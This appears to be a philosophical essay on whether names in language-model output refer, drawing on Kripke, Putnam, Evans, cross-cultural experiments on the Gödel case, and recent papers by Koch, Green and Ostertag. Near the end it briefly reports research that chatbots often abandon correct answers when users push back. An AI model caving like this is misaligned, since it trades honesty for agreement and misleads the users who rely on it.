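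The timing differs too, because a speaker selects a whole word and then works out its sounds, whereas a language model may produce a word in pieces. If the software splits "Peano" into "Pe" and "ano" and chooses each piece partly by chance, it might have drawn "ter" after "Pe" instead. It is then hard to say which name, if any, the model had selected when "Pe" appeared. The network's internal state may already have favoured "Peano", but finding out would mean examining that state, which Stone and Stojnić admit isn't straightforward. They also mention "glitch tokens", unusual inputs that reliably make models misbehave, and allow that in such cases the output may contain the wrong word or no word at all.

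In her earlier paper, Stojnić denies that parrots and recording devices produce words, partly because they lack "a human mental lexicon and language faculty". A language model lacks these too, so Stone and Stojnić need a looser condition to count its output as words. Any mechanism would qualify if it sorts what it receives into words, stores them and later selects among them. A tape recorder doesn't do this, so it still wouldn't qualify. The change seems reasonable, but the evidence from slips of the tongue doesn't directly support it, because all of that evidence comes from people.

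The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom Hawthorne and Lepore quote, uses a different standard. She holds that a parrot that mimics the English word "hello" produces that word, as does a child who copies out the French "il pleut" without understanding it. A Martian who happened to use the same sounds with the same meaning would be speaking Martian. By this standard, the ants still don't produce a word, because they copied nothing. If copying is enough, a language model hardly needs anything like a lexicon to produce English words.

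Two people's identical names are also harder for a model to keep apart than the two words spelled "racket". The two rackets appear in different contexts, but two obscure accountants called John Smith may not. Kaplan's mother had a doctor called Dr. Shapiro who referred her to a specialist also called Dr. Shapiro, and she never mixed up the names, even when comparing the two doctors' virtues to her son. But Kaplan also considers a person who has stored two men's names in memory as if they were one. He thinks there is no answer to which of the two words this person is using, and he is inclined to say that the person has said nothing at all. A model that had merged the two accountants would be in the same position. "Peano" is a safer case, since the surname is rare and in sentences about arithmetic it nearly always belongs to the same man.

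### Grammar, dust and a cough

*Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (Green 2025) offers a criterion that requires no mental lexicon and, apparently, no intention. It comes from J. L. Austin, whose lectures *How to Do Things with Words* shaped the study of speech acts. Austin used the term "phatic act" for the mere uttering of words that belong to a vocabulary and conform to a grammar. One can perform a phatic act without understanding the words or committing oneself to anything.

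Green's example is the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks"). A person who doesn't know what it means can still say it while treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. If they learn that "anakimbia" is another verb, they will agree that "Mbwa anakimbia" is also a sentence. Other people can quote this speaker, and the quoted sentence can be true or false even though the speaker doesn't understand it. But if dust settles on a countertop in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka", Green says the dust forms no words, because Swahili grammar had no influence on where it fell.

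The ants are in the same position as the dust, and Luke obviously meets the condition. Green thinks language models meet it too, since there is strong evidence that they acquire a sophisticated command of syntax. Their output would then consist of real words with their standard meanings. The argument covers "if", "not" and "every" as well as names, and it doesn't assume that models learn or process language as people do. Green presents it as an improvement on an argument by Steffen Koch, who holds that the names in a model's output inherit their reference from its training text.

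In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that Green has left out part of Austin's definition of a phatic act. Austin says that the words must belong to a vocabulary and that the speaker must utter them "as belonging to" it. Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them as words of that language. He cites Indrek Reiland's example of a competent English speaker who coughs and makes a noise that sounds exactly like "go", but hasn't uttered a word. Koch adds John Searle's case of an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who tries to pass for a German by reciting a line of German poetry he doesn't understand. On Koch's view, the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends his sounds to count as German. Green and Koch both assume that language models have no such intentions, which would mean that models perform no phatic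 acts.

Green has some good answers. He quotes the same definition from Austin, including the words "as belonging to", and can read them as requiring that the vocabulary and grammar of the language shape the utterance. The cough doesn't refute this reading, because Green's condition concerns how a particular utterance comes about. An irritated throat produced the cough, and English grammar played no part in it, even though the person who coughed knows English.

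He could also appeal to design. Green describes the machine that performs phatic acts as one "designed to convey information by means of conventional language", so its output might count as English because people built it to produce English. Stone and Stojnić make a similar point about chess programs, whose outputs we count as moves even though the programs don't intend to follow the rules. A gust of wind that pushes a pawn forward two squares has not made a move. Koch can't easily reject this answer, because his own argument gives the design of language models the role that intentions have in people.

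The soldier is a harder case for Green than the cough. Suppose he learned the line purely by ear and can't tell its nouns from its verbs. He still seems to be reciting German words, but his performance isn't sensitive to German grammar. Green could say that the poet's sensitivity to grammar shaped the line and that the soldier's recitation preserves the result. But a parrot or a tape recorder could preserve it just as well. This reply would bring Green close to Millikan's view, where what matters is that the sounds come from earlier uses of the language.

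In Koch's last example, a competent English speaker makes up a name at random, "Buguhajorishka", and a stranger somewhere happens to have that name. The speaker has never heard of the stranger and has no connection to them. Koch says the speaker has clearly not referred to the stranger, although the name fits into an English sentence as well as any other. Grammatical skill is too general to link a name to one particular person.

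Green can reply that the speaker hasn't used the stranger's name. A phatic act requires words from an existing vocabulary, and the speaker has invented a new string that matches one of those words by chance, as the Mbabaram "dog" matches the English one. This is a fair defence of his verdict, but it concedes Koch's main point, because something other than grammar then has to determine whether a string is the stranger's name or only matches it by chance. The same is true of the model's "Peano". English grammar treats "Peano" and "Gödel" alike, so a command of syntax can explain why a name appears at that point in the sentence but not whose name it is. To explain that, Green needs the kind of history that Kaplan, Stojnić and Koch all appeal to.

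Mandelkern and Linzen's thin sense of "word", on which any string of symbols counts, avoids these disputes. But it also means that Luke, the ants and the model have all produced the same word, as has anyone who writes about a different person called Peano. The account of reference therefore has to explain what connects some of these strings to the Italian mathematician.

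## How a name reaches someone the speaker knows almost nothing about

Luke knows very little that could connect his message to the Italian mathematician. In Mandelkern and Linzen's story, he had never heard of Peano until he read an article that said, in full, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He can't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false. If a friend asked who Peano was, Luke would say he was the person who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, a description that fits Gödel.

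According to descriptivism, a name refers to whatever fits the description its user associates with it. Luke's message would then be about Gödel and trivially true, since it would mean that whoever proved incompleteness proved incompleteness. But if a classmate texts back "No, that was Gödel", Luke will take this as a correction and withdraw what he said. He would have no reason to withdraw it if he had been talking about Gödel.

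Descriptivism was popular because it offered an explanation of how people can talk about Aristotle when nobody alive has met him. A description of what he did seems to be the only thing in their minds that could single him out. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave early versions of the view. John Searle and others later replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions, so that a name could still refer to its bearer even if speakers were wrong about a few details.

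### Kripke's case against descriptions

In *Naming and Necessity*, the text of lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, Kripke broke the cluster version into separate theses about the properties that a speaker believes X to have. According to these theses, the speaker believes that some of the properties, alone or together, belong to only one individual. If exactly one object has most of the properties, weighted by importance, then "X" refers to that object. Otherwise, "X" refers to nothing. Kripke also required that the properties not depend on the notion of reference, because the account would otherwise be circular.

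Many speakers use a name without having a description that singles out its bearer. Most people think of Cicero as a famous Roman orator, without supposing that Rome had only one. Someone may know that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" and have trouble telling him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke held that this person can still use "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Other speakers have a circular description. They identify Einstein as the discoverer of the theory of relativity, and if asked what that theory is, they answer that it is Einstein's.

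When a description does fit exactly one person, it may fit the wrong one. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the incompleteness theorem, and that Gödel had taken the manuscript and received the credit. The theorem is the only thing most people know about Gödel, so on the descriptivist view they would refer to Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke replied that "we simply are not" referring to Schmidt.

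Kripke used Peano to show that such errors are common. Many people in his audience knew Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano had credited Dedekind in footnotes that later readers ignored. If descriptivism were right, those people would have been referring to Dedekind whenever they said "Peano", and their sentence "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true rather than a mistake about the history of mathematics. Luke has made a bigger mistake of the same kind about Peano.

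A name can also refer when the description the speaker associates with it fits nobody. In another version of the Gödel story, atoms scattered at random on a sheet of paper formed what looked like a proof, and Gödel happened to find it. Nobody discovered the theorem in this version, but "Gödel" still refers to Gödel. The proof on the sheet is an accidental trace, like the ants' trail, while Gödel's name has an ordinary history.

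Kripke had two objections to choosing a more careful description, such as "the man to whom most people attribute the axioms", as the meaning of "Peano". First, most people might have learned to credit Dedekind. The description would then pick out Dedekind, but a speaker with an old textbook would still be making false statements about Peano. Second, if everybody used the name this way, nobody would have attributed the axioms to anyone, because whom each person meant would depend on whom the others meant.

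P. F. Strawson suggested in a footnote that one speaker can borrow a reference from another, so that "Gödel" could mean the man Jones calls "Gödel". Kripke agreed that speakers borrow references, but objected that they often forget or misremember their source. Suppose a speaker learned "Cicero" from people discussing the orator, but now wrongly believes the name came from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. The description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'" picks out the spy, but the speaker is still talking about the orator.

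Luke could also try the description "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen reply by adapting a point of Kripke's. Suppose both Peano and Gödel were called "Georg Kreisel" during their lives, and later generations renamed them. Nobody would then fit Luke's description, but his message would still be about Peano and false.

A descriptivist can still put the correct theory of reference, whatever it turns out to be, into the description. "Peano" would then mean something like "the person at the other end of the history of this name". Kripke credited Robert Nozick with observing that some such description must be available if anyone can state a theory of reference without using the notion of reference. This version gets Luke's case right, but only because the name's history, rather than Luke's beliefs about mathematics, now determines whom he refers to. It also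 requires Luke to understand, at least tacitly, how names get their bearers.

### A chain of speakers

In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, and it spreads from one speaker to the next. Someone far along this chain can refer to the person without being able to describe them or remember where they heard the name. Reference depends on the chain that actually connects the speaker to the person, not on what the speaker believes about it.

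Kripke called the first step a "baptism", although it need not involve a ceremony. The person who gives the name usually points at its bearer or is otherwise acquainted with them, but can sometimes pick them out by a description. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of other planets. If he named it Neptune before anyone saw it, he fixed the reference of "Neptune" by describing it as the planet causing those disturbances. The London police could likewise use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. Descriptivism is roughly right about these baptisms, but it wrongly supposes that every later speaker also fixes the name's reference with a description of their own.

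Luke's message fits this picture. People who knew Giuseppe Peano used his surname to talk about him. Mathematicians passed the name on in lectures and books, someone who had learned it there wrote the careless article, and Luke read it. The article also passed on a false belief about Peano, but the name in Luke's message still refers to him and not to Gödel. No similar chain connects Peano to the marks in the sand.

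Kripke said he was offering "a better picture", not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. He required each person who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from, and he thought even this might not be enough. For example, a causal chain may lead from children's talk of Santa Claus back to a historical saint, but the children probably aren't referring to the saint.

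In Kripke's other example, a teacher tells a class that Newton was the first person to think that a force pulls things towards the earth. The pupils acquire a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him before. Now suppose the teacher tells them that George Smith was the first person to square the circle. The teacher has made this up, using the first name that came to mind, which happens to be a neighbour's. A causal chain runs from the neighbour to the pupils, but Kripke doubted that they now have a false belief about him. Luke is like the Newton pupils if the writer of his article was confused about the history of logic. If the writer just wanted an Italian-sounding name to fill a gap, it is much less clear whom Luke's message was about.

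A speaker can refer to a man they know almost nothing about, which may seem odd. Gareth Evans, the philosopher who pressed the best-known objection to the causal picture, agreed that acquiring a name in this sense is easy, but he set a higher standard for thinking about its bearer. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these two views conflict if learning a name also enables people to think about its bearer, and that Evans's position needs major changes as a result. On Evans's standard, Luke might be able to send a false message about Peano without being able to think about him. That would be strange, but the message would still be false.

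### Water, elms and beeches

Putnam reached a similar conclusion about words for kinds of thing in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, almost exactly like Earth, where people speak what sounds like English. The liquid in its lakes and seas tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it isn't H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviated as XYZ. Visitors from Earth who analysed it would report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ.

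Putnam then moved the story back to about 1750, when nobody on either planet knew modern chemistry. A typical speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs, feelings and inner speech when they used the word "water". Putnam held that their words nevertheless referred to different liquids, and concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head". If the Earth speaker had come across a glass of XYZ and called it "water", he would have been mistaken, although chemists would have needed about fifty years to discover the mistake.

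Putnam explained the difference by looking at how people teach such a word. Someone who points at a glass and says "This liquid is water" is presenting a sample, not listing the properties that water must have. The word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample and as most of the stuff that speakers around them call "water". It takes science to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, and speakers may be unable to do so for a long time. The lesson doesn't count if the glass turns out to contain gin.

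Putnam used himself as an everyday example. He said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his "elm" referred to elms and his "beech" to beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen apply the same test here as they do to Luke's "Peano": if a speaker as ignorant as Putnam points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the remark is false.

Putnam explained such cases by what he called the division of linguistic labour. A person who wears a gold ring needs the word "gold" but doesn't need to know how to test the metal, because other people can. Putnam thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, and too little like steamships, which need a crew. Ordinary speakers who use "elm" defer to experts who can distinguish the trees, and Luke defers in the same sense to people who know who Peano was.

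Deference to living experts can't be the whole explanation, because there were no experts on the composition of water in 1750. The difference between the two planets then was the stuff people had applied the word to. Putnam mentioned that we could treat this as a division of labour across time, in which early speakers depend on later chemists, but he didn't develop the idea.

Speakers may still need some general knowledge. Putnam thought that competent speakers usually share a stereotype. For elms, it is little more than the idea that they are ordinary deciduous trees. Somebody who used "elm" only for a kind of soup would hardly count as having learned the word. But the stereotype fits beeches equally well, so it can't be what makes the word refer to elms.

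In a New Statesman (2025) piece, the philosopher Sarah Sawyer describes Twin Earth as a turning point for the whole discipline and says, "We're all externalists now." Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside its user's mind, such as the word's history. Externalists can still disagree about which facts matter, and tracing a name back through a complete chain of speakers can lead to the wrong referent.

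### How Madagascar got its name

In 1973 Evans objected to the causal picture with a case from an 1898 book on place names. According to the book, "Madagascar" was a version of the name of part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo applied it to the island after misunderstanding a report from Malay or Arab sailors. Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, and so did the people who learned it from him. Each link in the chain is intact and the chain leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island.

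Evans also imagined a case, which lecture notes from the University of Washington present alongside the real one. Two mothers name their newborns, and a nurse accidentally swaps the babies. The man everyone goes on to call Jack is not the baby whose mother named him Jack. But nobody in his life is wrong to call him that, and when his wife says that Jack is late for dinner, she is talking about her husband, not the stranger who was originally given the name.

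A defender of the causal picture can answer that a name still has contact with its bearer after it is introduced. Michael Devitt proposed that people ground a name again each time they apply it to something in front of them, and that enough of these later groundings can outweigh the first. For centuries, people on or near the great island have called it "Madagascar".

Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, defends the causal theory differently, by allowing that people can baptise things without meaning to. In his simplified history, Polo's description leads mapmakers to draw a large island called Madagascar off the east coast of Africa. Around 1500, a storm blows the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias off course to an island, which he concludes from his map is Madagascar. Dias thinks he is using an old name, but he has started a new practice of using it for the island he found.

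On this view, later events determine whether Dias merely made a mistake or performed a baptism. If nobody had copied him, his remark would have been an error about the mainland. Michaelson compares this to Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies", which were the first instance of scat singing only because other singers followed. A causal theorist who accepts this view has to give up the natural assumption that later events can't affect what an utterance refers to.

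Mistakes can move a name, but Luke's one false sentence in a text message has not moved "Peano" to Gödel. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift in the island's case to the sixteenth century and explains why the Gödel case is different. He distinguishes beliefs and intentions about a particular thing, which philosophers call *de re*, from those about whatever fits a description, which they call *de dicto*. A sailor who looks at the island and calls it "Madagascar" has that very island in mind. People who credit Gödel with the theorem have no thoughts about Schmidt in particular, and Luke has none about Gödel in particular. If Gödel had walked into Luke's logic class and the students had got into the habit of calling him Peano, the name might eventually have come to refer to him when they used it.

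### Asking students about Gödel

In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested these verdicts on students, whereas philosophers had mostly tested them on one another. Psychologists led by Richard Nisbett had reported that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners pay more attention to causes. Machery and colleagues therefore predicted that Westerners would favour Kripke's answer, on which the name's causal history matters, and East Asians would more often favour the person who best fits the description.

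The final sample was 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong, who all read the stories in English. In one story, all John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Schmidt wrote the proof and Gödel stole the manuscript. Participants had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit. A second story had the same structure but was about the astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih and the dates of the solstices.

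Each answer that agreed with Kripke scored one point, so a student could score between zero and two. The Americans averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, a statistically significant difference. The Americans took the name to refer to the thief in about 57 per cent of their answers, and the Hong Kong students did so in about 32 per cent. The gap was larger in an earlier pilot study with different stories, where 19 students at the College of Charleston averaged 1.42 and 32 students in Hong Kong averaged 0.65.

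Two other stories were about legends in which hardly anything is true. In one, German pupils learn that Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany, but the legend grew out of tales about a gentle Polish nobleman called Raditra, whose name changed along with the story. The Americans averaged 1.23 and the Hong Kong students 1.32, so the groups hardly differed, and most answers in both were that a pupil who talks about Attila is talking about Raditra. This supports Kripke's view, because Raditra fits none of the pupils' descriptions. Machery and colleagues were cautious about the result because the stories were long and complicated, and because students may have been reluctant to conclude that the speaker wasn't talking about anyone.

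The disagreement within each group matters as much as the difference between them. If only a little over half of the American answers agree with Kripke, his verdict on Gödel is far from obvious even to the people who were supposed to share it. Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers had no right to assume that everyone shares their judgements. They also anticipated the reply that trained philosophers judge such cases better, and suggested that years of training and selection may simply reinforce the approved answer.

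Critics have complained most often that the question "Who is John talking about?" is ambiguous between the semantic reference of the name and the speaker's reference, the person John means to talk about. A student could think that "Gödel" is the thief's name and still answer "the discoverer", because John is interested in the discoverer. Kripke had noticed that people who use "Gödel" may sometimes be mainly interested in whoever proved the theorem, but he denied that this gives the name a second reference.

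Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found another ambiguity: readers can take the question to mean whom John thinks he is talking about, or whom he is talking about given what they know and he doesn't. Their 2011 experiments showed that this ambiguity affected Westerners' answers, and they doubted that anyone had yet established a cultural difference. But in *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun* (2014), they and their colleagues reported a new study with Japanese participants, in which a difference remained after they clarified the question.

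Another concern was that the Hong Kong students had read the stories in English. Barry Lam gave new stories in Cantonese to Cantonese-speaking immigrants in southern California, and asked both whom a name referred to and whether a sentence containing it was true. He found no difference between them and English speakers that supported the original conclusion. Machery, Deutsch and colleagues replied in *Semantic intuitions* (2010), using a Chinese translation of the Gödel story, and found the original pattern again. The difference over this story therefore seems fairly robust, but it may not extend to other stories about names. Nobody has shown that attention to causes explains it, and Machery and colleagues had said in 2004 that their data didn't establish that explanation.

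The philosopher Jason Stanley doubted the finding's significance. In *What Kripke Should have Said* (2008), he pointed out that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against descriptivism. This is true, but the arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Kripke also argued, for example, that Aristotle might never have become a teacher or a philosopher, so "Aristotle" can't simply mean "the man who taught Alexander the Great". That argument shows that a name and a description differ in meaning, but as Kripke himself said, it leaves open whether a description determines which man the name refers to.

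Rejecting that possibility requires cases of ignorance and error. The Gödel story is a case of error, and so are Kripke's remarks about Peano and Dedekind, which have the advantage of being about real people. When historians discover that someone else deserves the credit for a theorem, they say that the famous mathematician didn't prove it, not that everyone had been using the famous mathematician's name to refer to an obscure one. The examples of Feynman and of Putnam's elms and beeches show that people can refer without any identifying description. The experiments on the Gödel story don't cover these cases.

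In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues reply to Devitt and other critics that their main target is a common style of argument, in which philosophers take a theory of reference as a premise and derive a conclusion about something else. Mandelkern and Linzen argue this way, from externalism to a claim about language models. If some people use "Gödel" for whoever proved the theorem, then what we should conclude about a string that mentions Peano might depend on whose usage we apply to it. A student who used names that way and sent Luke's message might even have said something true about Gödel. But the ants would not have said anything on either view of names, because they have no description in mind and their marks have no history of use.

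### Why not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues that even if Kripke and Putnam were right about all their cases, the history of a word can't by itself explain why it refers to one thing and not another. He is criticising what he calls naive externalism, a view he finds in Mandelkern and Linzen, although they don't explicitly endorse it. On this view, a word's reference depends on the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and the thing it stands for, and not on anybody's beliefs, experiences or ability to recognise that thing.

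Ostertag's argument relies on the idea that explanations are contrastive. When we ask why something happened, we usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and his friends José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis. This is a good explanation even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Ostertag requires such an explanation to cite a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. He calls this cause a difference maker, and it may be only part of what caused the result.

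When people on Earth use "water", the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ. If there is no XYZ in our part of the universe, history can explain why, because H2O belongs to the history of the word and XYZ doesn't. But belonging to that history can't explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because oxygen belongs to it too. Every lake, glass and raindrop from which anyone learned the word contained both.

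Our use of "water" traces back to oxygen as well as to H2O, and both were present at the original baptism, so neither the word's history nor its baptism explains why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Ostertag therefore considers whether Putnam's idea of deference can do better. The community as a whole can't sensibly defer to itself. It could defer to chemists, who might be disposed to say "water" when H2O is present, but oxygen is also present on every such occasion.

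Chemists, like everybody else, ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure H2O. So we can't separate H2O from oxygen by claiming that chemists use "water" only in the presence of pure samples of H2O and have no such habit with pure samples of oxygen.

The last repair restricts the claim to chemists' scientific communications. Ostertag has two objections. First, ordinary speakers would have to defer to chemists' scientific remarks but ignore their orders in restaurants, and it is hard to see how they could do this without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that naive externalism leaves out. Second, chemists don't use the word in one way even at work. Michael Weisberg describes a chemist who asks a colleague for more warm water to keep a reaction at a steady temperature. Ordinary water, with its usual mixture of isotopes, will do. If the chemist's experiment is sensitive to isotopes,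 the same request means something stricter. So it is doubtful that expert use picks out a single chemical kind for everyone else to defer to.

The objection is strong against the view Ostertag describes, but Putnam's account can answer it. In his account, the teacher points at the glass and says "this liquid", and the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. The oxygen atoms in H2O are not a liquid, so the word doesn't apply to them. This answer relies on the speakers' understanding that they are naming a liquid, as well as on history. Ostertag acknowledges that naive externalism is more austere than anything its founders proposed. Rhee similarly worries that reference looks too thin if it is only a historical connection between a word and an object.

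Externalists could also reply that a partial explanation is all they need. If someone asks why "water" refers to H2O, it may be enough to say that our use of the word traces back to H2O. This answer shouldn't be expected to explain why the word refers to H2O rather than to every alternative a philosopher can think of. Ostertag considers this reply in a footnote and grants that it is technically an answer, but he denies that it explains anything once everyone in the conversation knows that the word also traces back to oxygen.

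That response is fair if the contrast with oxygen is the one at issue. But Mandelkern and Linzen began by asking why Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano when the ants' identical marks don't. History is a difference maker here by Ostertag's own standard, because Luke's word has a chain leading back to Peano and the ants' marks have none. Mandelkern and Linzen also say only that a word's history "can largely determine" its reference, and that the chain has to be of the right kind. On this reading, the question about oxygen doesn't refute their position.

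But a partial explanation supports a weaker conclusion. John's untreated syphilis explains why he got paresis and his friends didn't, but we can't infer that the next person with untreated syphilis will get it too. Similarly, if history is only part of what gives Luke's word its reference, then a language model whose "Peano" also has a history in human writing has met one requirement, but we can't yet conclude that its word refers. To conclude that it does, an externalist has to say what the other requirements are.

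The gap that Ostertag identifies arises with people's names too, not only with water or machines. Whenever someone pointed to Peano and used his name, they also pointed to his head, and every chain that leads back to the man also leads back to his head. History alone therefore doesn't explain why Luke's message is about the man rather than his head. Presumably, it is about the man because people use surnames for whole people. Luke understands this, but it is doubtful that his understanding determines what the name refers to, because the people who named Peano and talked about him had already determined that before Luke read the article.

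Luke's intention to use the name as his source did doesn't help him. If nothing had settled whether the source's "Peano" stood for the man or for his head, Luke would inherit the same uncertainty. So if the objection is sound, and both Luke and a model are supposed to get their reference from history alone, it counts equally against both. If earlier speakers settled what the name stood for in Luke's case, they also settled it in the texts that a model learns from. Luke could still have an advantage in how he took the name from the article, but the question about oxygen doesn't reveal one.

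## Whether training passes reference on to a language model

Suppose a language model learns from the article that Luke read, along with much other writing, and later outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's "Peano" traces back to Peano by the right kind of causal chain. If it does, the name refers to Peano. Luke could refer to Peano without any experience of him or any true belief about what he did, so a model's lack of these can't be what stops its "Peano" from referring.

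Mandelkern and Linzen call whether training passes reference on to a language model a tricky question, and they don't claim to have settled it. Against the argument from form, they hold that a model's inputs have "particular histories of referential use". A model has no access to the history of "Peano", but neither did Luke, who still referred to Peano even though he was wrong about where the history of the name led.

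The dispute then depends on whether a model belongs, in the relevant sense, to a community that uses the name. Perhaps members must be disposed to draw the inferences that other members draw. For example, anyone who knows the word "elm" can infer from "This is an elm" that the thing is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that this requirement would exclude models, since text is full of connections between words and models are good at learning them. A model trained on a wide range of text will probably draw more of the usual inferences about Peano than Luke does.

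Mandelkern and Linzen mention an earlier paper, from 2006, in which David DeVault, Iris Oved and Matthew Stone argued that externalism did not support reference for the language software of the day but could in principle support it for other systems. In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models.

### A life behind a screen

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation from the world is no obstacle to reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds directly to his brainwaves. Izzy gradually learns to use it with apparent competence, and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has joined our speech community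 and has referred to Peano. On an externalist view, he can refer to Peano despite his isolation because other people's uses of the name supply the connection that he can't supply himself.

The case of Izzy is a good answer to Putnam, who denied that two coupled machines could refer to apples because they had no way to perceive apples or do anything with them. Izzy has never seen an apple either. If his word "apple" refers to apples, then a lack of ordinary perception doesn't rule out reference in a language model.

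But Izzy has a human brain, and he wants something when he writes "Get me out of here!" Readers may grant that his words refer because they assume he means what he writes. The example takes away nearly all of a person's sensory input but leaves the mind in place. A model may have the same input as Izzy and still lack something his mind contributes, most obviously an intention.

### The aardvark called Napoleon

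Kripke's condition is that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. In his example, he wouldn't satisfy this condition if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark. A causal chain would lead from the emperor to the aardvark's name, but the name wouldn't refer to the emperor.

Ostertag thinks that externalists who are optimistic about language models have overlooked the role of intention in Kripke's picture. Kripke occasionally spoke of a causal or historical connection, but when he described how a name passes from one person to the next, he talked about what the receiver intends. On Ostertag's reading, a speaker's "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person who passed on the name used it for Nixon and the speaker intends to refer to the same man. A model that can't have such an intention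 would not be part of the chain of speakers who pass on the name, however much human writing it had processed.

Ostertag still leaves open whether models' words refer. He thinks they do if models can have the right referential intentions, or if Kripke was wrong and deference to the community is not an essential part of using a name. He calls this "a big if". To settle the first condition, we would have to find out what intentions are and whether models have them. Whether using a name requires deference is a question about people, which we can investigate without knowing anything about computers.

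The condition may be easy or hard to meet, depending on what the speaker must intend. Mandelkern and Linzen begin with a demanding version, in which a speaker must intend the name to refer to whoever fits their main beliefs about its bearer. Luke is a counterexample, because he intends to name whoever proved incompleteness but names Peano instead. More plausibly, a speaker must intend the name to refer to whatever its history in the community makes it refer to. Even this would be too strict if it required explicit thought about reference and speech communities, since a three-year-old who asks where Daniel is has no such thought but has certainly used Daniel's name.

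That leaves an implicit intention. The child is one of the people who use the name "Daniel" and is set to use it as they do, in some way the child couldn't put into words. Luke meets this condition, but ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do, and they warn against setting a standard for models that a child would fail. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and Jacob Andreas has argued that a model may learn to represent writers' communicative intentions because this helps it predict their words. But someone could hold that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own, and that models have neither.

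The warning is fair, but we have evidence about children that is hard to get for models. A child who calls the wrong man Daniel will accept a correction, look for the right man and get the name right next time. A chatbot will also often withdraw a claim about Peano when a user objects, which looks like Luke's response to his classmate. But Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that chatbots frequently retreat from correct answers too when challenged. So a chatbot that backs down may be conforming to the user's wishes rather than to the way English speakers use a name.

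### What Koch thinks the design can do

Most of the recent debate concerns whether something other than an intention could make a model's words refer. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, grants the sceptic that models have no mental states, but argues that the names in their output still refer.

Koch treats learning a name separately from using it later. Someone who mentions Obama usually intends to tell their listener something about Obama. They rarely also intend to use "Obama" in the way that their source did, because people use familiar names automatically. Koch therefore thinks that later uses keep the name's reference as long as the speaker has no conflicting intention. Kipper and Soysal had objected that, if intentions matter only when we learn a name, nobody could change how they use it afterwards. Koch replies that a later intention to use the name differently does change its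 reference, so a historian who has written about Napoleon for years can still name an aardvark "Napoleon".

Learning a name takes more than hearing a string and then producing it. Something has to ensure that the new speaker's uses continue the old ones. In people, this can be an intention to use the name for whoever the others use it for. But Koch argues that Kripke introduced the intention only to exclude people who knowingly depart from the existing use. We can also exclude such departures by building a system that doesn't make them. Engineers build language models "to pick up and henceforth apply words in just the same way" as the texts they learn from, so in Koch's view the design does for a model what the intention does for a person. Mallory, whom Koch quotes, had objected that no "intentional repetitions on the part of the machine" hold the chain of uses together, but Koch can agree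 because his account doesn't require them.

The argument is about borrowing names that already exist. A text-only model can't point at a baby and name it, although Koch allows that a model could introduce a name through a description. He also allows that a chatbot can borrow a name during a conversation. If a user writes about a neighbour called Ottilie, the "Ottilie" in the reply can refer to that neighbour. This borrowing is limited to the chat unless the conversation later becomes training data.

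Green objects to the words "in just the same way". Models use statistics about text to represent pieces of language as positions in a continuous space, and people don't appear to learn words like that. Models and people also do different things with words. Someone on a beach can look at a ball and call it red, which a text-only model can't do. The training text also contains apologies and warnings, and Koch himself doesn't claim that a model can apologize or warn.

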